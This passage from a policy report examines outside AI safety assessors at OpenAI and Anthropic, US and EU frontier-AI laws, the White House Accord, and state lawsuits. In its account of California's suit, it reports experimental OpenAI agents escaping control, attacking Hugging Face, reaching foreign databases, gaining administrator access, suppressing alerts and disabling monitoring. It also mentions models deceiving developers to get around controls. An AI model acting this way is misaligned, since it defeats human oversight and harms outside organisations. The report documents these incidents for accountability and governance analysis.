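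METR took no payment, although it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction choices. They stand by their conclusions, but any examiner who depends on developers for future invitations has a reason to be tactful.

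METR and Redwood were also testing OpenAI's internal monitoring system that summer, under tighter terms. Each sent one researcher, who used OpenAI's devices and was accompanied by OpenAI staff on site, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They found several new weaknesses and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. The public got only a broad summary, and the two nonprofits couldn't reveal what OpenAI had redacted from it. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses in its production safeguards, but the researchers hadn't verified this.

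### The September pledges and Anthropic's programme

Embedded assessors stay for weeks or months, so they can follow up odd results, watch how decisions develop and hear from employees who would never write to a stranger. Dario Amodei promised them employee-level access in his essay of 12 September 2026, two days after Ticong's report on the UK institute. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would also give them "employee-like" access.

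The two companies then had to agree terms with the examiners. In October, Reuters reported that both had sought considerable control over what outsiders could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on, according to a source in a later Reuters story carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

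On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may otherwise talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risks.

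METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories the two agreed on beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. These terms come close to the original promise. Because they cover the company's practices, they also let METR examine whether Anthropic's leaders follow their own rules.

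METR is the only organisation with this level of access. Anthropic has created two lower tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow pieces of work and need Anthropic's approval to publish. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing one chapter of the August Risk Report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said of METR's team that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had compared its programme to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks, and Krell pointed out that banks get whole teams with decades of established procedure. His company sells security services, but his point is sound. Six people with an employee's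 access will also be unable to read most of the documents that a whole workforce produces.

#### An early test of redaction

METR published another study of Anthropic on 5 November, two weeks before the company's shares began trading. From 12 August to 29 October, it examined internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

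Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR acknowledged that readers therefore had to trust its judgement more than they ideally should. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing the details would have revealed commercial secrets and shown other developers how to go faster (a post in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). He also said the study had begun well before the September pledge and was separate from the embedded programme.

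His argument is reasonable for a recipe that competitors could copy, but it also applies to the facts outsiders need to judge whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for automated AI research. Cotra, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concludes from METR's report and Anthropic's policy that the company has already reached the "dramatic acceleration" the policy describes. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis, including where it stands against the policy. Few outsiders could have challenged the company on this question without METR's access, and most readers still can't tell who is right.

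### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which all study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. OpenAI said the work also supported its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. thezvi quotes many of the agreements' terms. How the terms vary between assessors is described by Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. The last column of the table gives METR's terms at Anthropic for comparison.

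| | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Risks, incidents and company practices |
| Duration | Four months | Not reported | Not reported | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Not reported |
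| Models and data | Selected models, including unreleased ones, with training data, test results and monitoring records | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Versions of the model from that run, with transcripts and monitoring records | Selected models, including unreleased ones, with alignment tests and safety documents | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams, without customer data, privileged material or architecture |
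| Staff | People OpenAI has approved; it must be told before substantive talks with others | Not reported | Not reported | People OpenAI has approved | Staff may speak as they would to a colleague |
| Redaction | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information | Confidential information | Confidential information | Narrow, agreed categories |
| Publication | Two reports | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Findings, after redaction | Findings, except on models used only internally | Assessments that Anthropic can't veto |
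| Payment and conflicts | Payment not reported; has tested earlier OpenAI models | Payment not reported; OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company | No payment, but accepts free use of models | Not reported | No payment, but accepts free use of models |

#### Employee-like access

None of the four has an employee's access in the ordinary sense. An employee can usually ask any colleague a question and read much of what they write to each other. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors really seemed able to talk to staff and that "nobody has access to internal Slack", the company's messaging system (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*).

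The list of approved interviewees matters most for an examination of leaders. A manager worried about what an employee might reveal can leave that person off the list. If the employee approaches Apollo anyway, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so the employee can't speak in confidence. Message archives would partly make up for this, because they record what people thought before they knew anyone would ask.

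Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. That gives OpenAI some reason to confirm true but awkward facts, since readers will notice a refusal. The restriction on publishing also protects the company from rumours. However, readers who see a refusal won't know how serious the unconfirmed information was.

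thezvi's broader objection is that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Apollo will examine four claims about models, such as whether training rewarded them for undermining their developers. METR will choose its own priorities, but within a single training run, and OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than METR had proposed. Transluce's planned second assessment comes closest to examining leaders, because it would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

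Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also criticised the programme. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week he had seen assessors negotiating for small improvements in access and had asked colleagues why, given Altman's promise. He said nobody had a good answer.

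The three fired employees knew the work well, though they may hold a grudge. According to thezvi, OpenAI said it dismissed them for improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not that was fair, remaining staff may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor, even one on the approved list.

OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded assessment and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list and request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said they would have deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI's reply addresses part of the complaint about interviews, but not the complaint about internal messages.

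Narrow assessments have an advantage, because a team of six that spends four months on four claims about a model may reach firmer conclusions than it would if it tried to cover a whole company. If OpenAI had announced four specialised technical reviews, it would have deserved much of the credit it asked for, but it had promised something else. The terms METR obtained at Anthropic a month earlier show that a developer can grant much more.

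### Formal audit

In a formal audit, the examiner checks the company against a standard that neither can change for that audit, and then gives an opinion. Since 2002, US law has required a listed company's audit committee, rather than its management, to hire and oversee its financial auditor. The law also bars auditors from selling their clients many other services and requires a new lead partner after five years.

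Congress adopted these rules after the collapse of Enron, an energy company whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved misleading accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen had complete access to Enron's books, but if it had challenged the accounts, it could have lost the other work, which brought in more than half of its income from Enron.

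An AI audit could show how leaders handle release decisions, which the other examinations can't. An auditor could compare every release with the company's safety framework and ask for the test results, the advisers' recommendation and the name of whoever accepted the remaining risk. This would reveal what OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended on GPT-6 Astra and whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has ever refused to sign.

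However, auditors, like whistleblowers, can only report a breach if the company's rules are firm enough to be broken. A clean opinion on a weak framework could even mislead the public into taking it as proof that the models are safe. Auditors would therefore need minimum standards set outside the company, which the industry doesn't yet have.

### Paying the examiners

Anthropic's published conditions for an outside evaluator of its most advanced models include financial and operational independence from the company. On 18 September it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years, and Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic says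 the money should eventually come from a pooled fund or governments.

More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter the same day asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They wrote that, at a minimum, AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it or make any payment depend on its findings. Accenture probably fails this test even if its fee is fixed, because it has a large business helping clients adopt Anthropic's models. It would risk that income by publishing a damaging report.

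METR is funded by donations, and in August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. It says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, though it accepts free use of their models. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR criticised Anthropic's risk reasoning in May and published an awkward finding just before the company's listing, which counts against the suspicion of favouritism. But personal ties can still affect which questions an examiner thinks to ask, and readers can't detect that from published reports.

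### Questions for an examiner

A board, regulator or journalist can ask these questions about any outside examination:

- Who chose the examiner, and can the company reject individual members of the team? Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each researcher.
- Who pays for the work, and could an unwelcome finding cost the examiner its next contract?
- Does the examiner, or its parent company, sell anything else to the developer or hope to?
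- Do the examiner's staff or donors own shares in the developer, have close ties to its leaders or expect to work there?
- Who wrote the questions, and did the company rule any out?
- Can the examiner collect evidence itself, or only request it from the people under examination?
- Can any employee speak to the examiner in private, without managers learning who it was?
- Who decides what to redact, and may the examiner say publicly that a redaction was unjustified?
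- Can the company end the arrangement early, and would the public find out?
- Has the examiner ever published something the company disliked and then been invited back?

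## Laws, regulators and courts

Anthropic was free to withhold a model from the UK AI Security Institute, and OpenAI can choose which of its staff an assessor may interview. But a regulator or court can compel a company to produce evidence and penalise it for breaking a rule. The effect on the company's leaders depends on whom the law holds responsible, what it holds them responsible for, and how severe the penalties are.

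### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, adopted in September 2025, places its main duties on large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a safety framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risks, how it uses the results when deciding whether to release a model or use it widely in-house, and how it protects the model from theft. The framework must also describe the internal governance that ensures staff do all this.

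SB 53 doesn't specify how companies should govern safety, so a company can comply by describing either a safety chief who can block a release or one who only gives advice.

Large developers may not make materially misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model or theft of the model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, as does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

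The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 injured nobody, so OpenAI had to report it under SB 53 only if it fell into the last category, and lawyers could disagree about whether it did.

Only the attorney general can sue under these provisions. The company pays a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is.

### New York's RAISE Act and the audit laws

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state legislature passed a stricter version in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought it close to SB 53. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

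Neither law requires an independent audit, although California's lawmakers considered requiring one before they passed SB 53. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits. Without an auditor, the attorney general may learn only from the company or a whistleblower that the company has broken a promise in its framework.

California also passed laws on AI auditors in 2026. Such laws can hold auditors accountable as well as developers. Their value depends on how well they prevent conflicts of interest like Arthur Andersen's when it audited Enron. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom asking for independent audits and shutdown controls under SB 53, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*.

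### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union's AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models and places extra duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of these models must test and secure them, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

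The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Many of the agents that caused trouble in 2026 were experimental, so a company could dispute whether the Act covered what they did.

The EU's code of practice offers companies a way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The safety and security chapter commits signatories to dividing responsibility for risk within the company. At least one senior executive must support and monitor risk management, and must not also run the business activities that may create the risk, such as research or product development.

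This rule goes further than anything in the American laws, and it fits poorly with how two signatories have organised themselves. Anthropic made its chief science officer its Responsible Scaling Officer, and OpenAI put its head of safety under an executive who also runs research. Either company could comply by giving the monitoring role to someone else, but neither has publicly said it has done so.

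### What the fines would cost a developer

Anthropic's annualised revenue was slightly under $70 billion in the third quarter of 2026. For a company with annual revenue of $70 billion, the EU's maximum fine of 3% of revenue would be $2.1 billion, or 11 days of revenue. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is about seven and a half minutes of revenue. California would have to prove 2,100 separate violations, each warranting the maximum fine, to reach the EU figure.

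Suppose this company could launch a new model a month early by skipping tests that its framework requires, and the model would add 5% to its revenue. The extra month would bring in about $290 million. Even if California were certain to fine the company $1 million, the company would still gain about $289 million. With a possible European fine of $2.1 billion, skipping the tests would be worth it to the company only if it thought the chance of that fine was below about 14%.

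These figures are simplified. Revenue isn't profit, and regulators rarely impose the maximum. The EU also bases its maximum fine on the previous year's turnover, which makes it much lower for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Breaching SB 53 could also cost a company far more than the fine if it drove customers away or gave shareholders the legal violation they need for an oversight claim in Delaware. But the fine alone gives a chief executive almost no financial reason to delay a launch.

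### Whether any law names an officer

Unlike British banking law, these laws do not make any particular executive answerable. The regulator that fined TSB's chief information officer could point to a document stating his responsibilities, but California's attorney general has nothing similar for a frontier developer.

Lawmakers have considered making individual senior staff answerable for compliance. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to sign a yearly statement of compliance. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have made developers designate senior staff responsible for compliance, but the amended law relies on California's looser language about internal governance. The EU's code comes closest because signatories must assign the work to particular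 executives, but the company chooses those executives and pays any fine.

Requiring an AI developer's chief executive to sign its risk report would be a modest step. Since 2002, the chief executive and finance chief of every company listed in the United States have had to certify its financial reports, and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. The main benefit is that they ask harder questions before they sign. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now has to certify the company's financial reports, but no law requires him to certify its Risk Report.

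New York may be best placed to add such a rule. Its Department of Financial Services already requires the top executive and the chief information security officer of each bank and insurer it supervises to sign a yearly statement on cybersecurity.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord, a one-page agreement on frontier AI. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

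The text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length, commits each company to four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
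- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the work, receives reports from the internal team and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

This resembles the three lines model that banks use, with a board committee on top. But the committee has no stated power to stop a release, so it is weaker than OpenAI's SSC. The text also doesn't define "independent", so Zuckerberg could keep his promise at Meta by appointing the committee through a board that he can replace. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement establishes no common auditor or testing method and leaves the companies to develop standards together.

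Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally binding, because Congress didn't pass it, no regulator administers it, and it contains no deadlines or penalties. It gives members of the public no right to sue. The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law later. The accord follows the approach of an executive order that Trump signed in June. Under that order, developers can choose whether to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, as O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*.

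The accord might still have an indirect legal effect. The companies told the public they were committed to these controls "regardless of whether this is required". If one of them never appointed an auditor, a regulator could argue that it had deceived its customers. American regulators have long used this argument against companies that break their own privacy policies, and California is now making a version of it against OpenAI.

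### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. It was the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters. The state can add up to 100 more defendants. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

#### The two claims

The first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. But the state alleges that OpenAI removed protections from experimental models, ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped,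 and broke its own internal policies. The state also treats the agents' unauthorised access to other organisations' computers as a violation.

The second claim is public nuisance, an old doctrine covering conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. Courts usually have to weigh the harm against the conduct's usefulness. California argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

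Nuisance law has a mixed record against manufacturers. California courts held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, partly because it thought judges would be doing lawmakers' work. OpenAI could make the same argument about frontier AI. But it was running the agents itself when they attacked, which helps the state, because OpenAI can't blame what happened after a sale as a paint or drug company can.

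#### Eighty incidents and a culture of growth

California says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK points out that the figure comes from the company's own reports and doesn't mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some incidents may have been trivial, but the state says that in others, agents reached foreign government databases containing health information and gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

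Bonta attributes the attack to a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". A bad culture isn't illegal in itself, but the allegation supports the claim that the attack was foreseeable and directs attention to the people who set the company's priorities. To prove it, the state would need evidence such as warnings that managers received and overrode. The decision on 7 July to restart the paused tests is an obvious place to look. State lawyers could question witnesses under oath about who approved the restart and what they knew, which METR's report left open.

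#### What the state wants

Bonta wants a court order that makes OpenAI stop breaking the law and test its models safely. He also wants the company to pay civil penalties, return money it obtained through unfair practices and give up any resulting profits. The court order could matter more than the money, because a judge can supervise compliance for years and hold a company in contempt if it defies the order.

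The penalty is up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so the total depends on what counts as a violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as a violation by both defendants, the maximum would be $400,000 in total. If it counted each of a million Californians who had received a misleading assurance, the maximum would be $2.5 billion for each defendant. A California appeals court accepted a large count in 2022, when it upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 for each violation, for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

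#### The alleged obstruction

Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. The state alleges the company has thwarted the investigation since then. It says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and that most of what it handed over was public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders.

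OpenAI disputes that it has been uncooperative. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Companies often negotiate over broad subpoenas. Some of the records could help an attacker, which is a reason to give them to the state in confidence rather than withhold them. The lawsuit gives Bonta another way to get the records, because a judge can rule on OpenAI's objections and order it to produce any records it has no valid reason to withhold.

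California's case relies heavily on OpenAI's own disclosures, including its October report that agents used inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Another developer's lawyers might conclude that it is safer to look less hard for incidents, or to publish less about them. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring companies to report such incidents.

#### Whether OpenAI has been singled out

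Pusateri mainly replied that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also cited the company's stronger safeguards and the technical and independent reports it had published.

The problem extends beyond one company, as Anthropic has disclosed break-ins by its own models. Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, TheWrap reports. Four advocacy groups had also sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies on 12 November under the same unfair competition law, according to Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Under that law, private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property, but the attorney general doesn't have to.

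The reply is weaker as a legal defence. A driver can't usually escape a speeding fine by pointing out that others were speeding too. Industry practice could help OpenAI argue that its precautions were reasonable, but courts don't treat it as decisive. In a 1932 case about tugboats that lacked working radios, Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting available safety equipment. Other companies' failures also wouldn't make OpenAI's assurances about its own testing true if those assurances were misleading.

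#### Why California used general law

Bonta built the case on two much older laws rather than on SB 53, California's law for frontier AI. The most likely reasons are that SB 53 defines an incident narrowly, sets low fines, doesn't directly ban unsafe testing and doesn't provide for the return of profits.

OpenAI's framework also gives management so much discretion that a breach would be hard to prove. Under the older laws, the state can argue that the conduct was unfair or dangerous even if the framework permitted it. The state can also use SB 53 indirectly, because the ban on unlawful practices covers violations of other statutes.

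Under general law, a developer can't know in advance what a judge will consider adequate containment, and a judge in San Francisco may know little about training AI agents. The case could take years, during which OpenAI will probably replace the models and test systems at issue several times. A specific rule that untested agents must have no route to the internet would be clearer and quicker to enforce. Until lawmakers write one, the state has to rely on laws that cover almost any business.

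### Other states and the question of personal liability

Most of the other state cases concern harm to ChatGPT users. Eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Oregon followed on 17 November. It accuses OpenAI of misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe for children and wants at least $2.035 billion, according to *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (Jefferson Public Radio, 2026). That amount is more than 2,000 times SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation, and almost as much as the European ceiling for a company with revenue of $70 billion. OpenAI says it has built protections for young users and will keep improving them.

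Florida went further in June by suing Sam Altman personally, along with five OpenAI companies. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists claims including deceptive practices, negligence and public nuisance, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that Altman and OpenAI put speed and profit ahead of users' safety and ignored repeated warnings from experts.

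Florida therefore didn't need a statute that names the chief executive. Officers are generally liable for deception or negligence they personally took part in, but not simply because of their title. Personal involvement is much harder to show than a breach by the company, since Florida must connect Altman himself to particular statements or decisions. A written record of who accepted the risk of each release would make such cases easier to bring, and would also help executives who had acted carefully to defend themselves.

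### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, was investigating AI companies by 30 September, according to *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026). In mid-October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands (legally enforceable requests for evidence) for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. A source cited in Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* said the FTC also plans to seek testimony from top executives at both companies and to send demands to other companies later.

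The demands aren't accusations. If the FTC finds that a company deceived consumers or treated them unfairly, it can seek an order controlling the company's future conduct. It usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but a company that breaks an order can face very large fines. Facebook, now Meta, paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating an earlier order on privacy.

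Such orders can also bind individuals. The Facebook settlement required Zuckerberg to certify regularly that the company was following its privacy programme, with civil and criminal penalties for false certification. In 2023, after a data breach at the alcohol delivery company Drizly, the FTC ordered its chief executive, James Cory Rellas, to set up a security programme at any future company he runs that collects data on more than a set number of people. A similar order against a frontier AI developer could require its chief executive to certify that the company follows its safety framework. No current AI law requires that certification.

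It is less clear whether the FTC will want that. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on the White House's AI task force, which Engadget describes as more concerned with keeping American industry ahead than with regulation. The FTC's authority also fits some harms better than others. The agency protects consumers, and Hugging Face hadn't bought the product of the company that attacked it. The FTC would have an easier case if it could show that OpenAI or Anthropic had misled customers about its safety practices.

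## Setting a policy position and defending it in public

Frontier developers help shape the laws they later have to obey. Legislators ask the companies' staff which tests are feasible, company lobbyists propose amendments, and chief executives publish essays about how governments should treat the industry. Outsiders can learn from a company's safety framework who approves a release, but not who decides whether the company supports or opposes a bill.

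### Who decides and who speaks

In most large companies, government affairs staff track a bill, lawyers estimate the cost of complying, technical staff judge whether the rules are workable, and senior executives choose a position. The company can then write to legislators in its own name or have a trade association do so. Chamber of Progress, a group whose backers include Google and Amazon, campaigned against California's SB 1047 in 2024. The group's backers could benefit from the campaign without defending its arguments themselves.

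Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, worked in Bill Clinton's White House and later led policy at Airbnb. When President Trump signed his order on voluntary testing in June 2026, O'Brien quoted Lehane as wanting safety frameworks "informed by technical expertise". OpenAI's safety staff, who have the most relevant expertise, work under its research leaders, not Lehane. This makes it harder for lobbyists to influence their findings, but someone senior has to make sure the lobbyists hear about awkward results.

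Close ties between research and policy advocacy can cause trouble. Wired reported in December 2025 that the economist Tom Cunningham had left OpenAI after telling colleagues that its economic research team was turning into an advocacy arm.

Anthropic reorganised its policy work in March 2026. Jack Clark, the co-founder who had led it, took charge of the new Anthropic Institute, which includes the team that tests models for dangerous abilities. Sarah Heck took over public policy. But Dario Amodei usually announces the company's main positions himself, often on his personal website.

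Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, oversees its lawyers and lobbyists, while its safety councils are part of Google DeepMind. Both chains of command lead to chief executive Sundar Pichai. Joel Kaplan, a former deputy chief of staff to President George W. Bush, took over Meta's global affairs in January 2025 and announced that July that Meta wouldn't sign the EU's code of practice. Mark Zuckerberg can settle any dispute between Meta's policy and safety staff because he runs and controls the company.

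Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, speaks for the company on regulation, and its responsible AI office has been part of his legal and external affairs department. A board committee oversees public policy, so directors can regularly question the company's positions, though they may not get to vote on them.

The mission bodies at OpenAI and Anthropic have little formal say over lobbying. The approval right of OpenAI's SSC doesn't obviously cover the company's position on a bill, and Anthropic's Trust votes only on directors and some Risk Reports. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a partial exception. It includes recommendations for the whole industry, and the directors have some control over these because the board must approve changes to the policy.

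### State safety laws

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that a federal agency should license the most capable models. The following year, California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required developers to test such models, keep the ability to shut them down and hire outside auditors. OpenAI opposed the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's sponsor that the federal government should set rules on these models' risks and that the bill could drive talent out of California. This was compatible with Altman's request for a federal agency, but Congress had no comparable bill close to passing, and two former employees complained that Altman had called for regulation and then opposed it when it was proposed.

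In July 2024 Anthropic objected to two parts of SB 1047, California's AI safety bill: a new state agency, and the attorney general's power to sue over poor safety practices before any harm had occurred. The bill's sponsor dropped the agency and narrowed the power to sue. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he wasn't certain. Anthropic's expertise had helped make the bill more workable, but the changes also reduced the company's own legal risk. Google and Meta opposed even the amended bill, Elon Musk supported it, and Newsom vetoed it.

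Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a much lighter bill than SB 1047, in September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI's Chris Lehane had written to Newsom that August, asking California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code or a testing agreement with the federal government. A year later, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked Newsom to strengthen SB 53 with independent audits and shutdown controls, both of which had been in SB 1047.

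Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic campaigned for New York's RAISE Act. Clark said in June 2025 that Anthropic had no official position on it, and he worried that small companies could face large fines for technical violations. In December, after Governor Hochul had made the law similar to SB 53, both companies welcomed it and asked Congress to pass a federal law.

### Federal preemption

A federal law can set a minimum that states may exceed, or it can override state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from the hundreds of AI bills before state legislatures, and Google also asked for preemption. That spring, Republicans in Congress proposed barring states from regulating AI for ten years. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta supported the ban. Amodei attacked the ban in the New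 York Times. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* describes this among several public fights. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

Anthropic's position has since moved. In June 2026, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* opposed preemption unless Congress passed a law at least as strong as the framework the company was proposing, which could then displace state laws on the same safety issues. By November, Amodei wanted any federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. He wanted states to stay free to go further in most areas, and gave the urgency of the situation as his reason.

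OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Such rules could set a minimum for every state or replace stricter state laws. The distinction matters in assessing the proposal because the main difference between OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 was over whether federal law should preempt state laws.

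### Slowing development

Anthropic asked governments for more as 2026 went on. In January, its CEO, Amodei, still thought that laws should start with transparency, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In June he asked for mandatory tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports. On 12 September he called on the whole industry to slow down.

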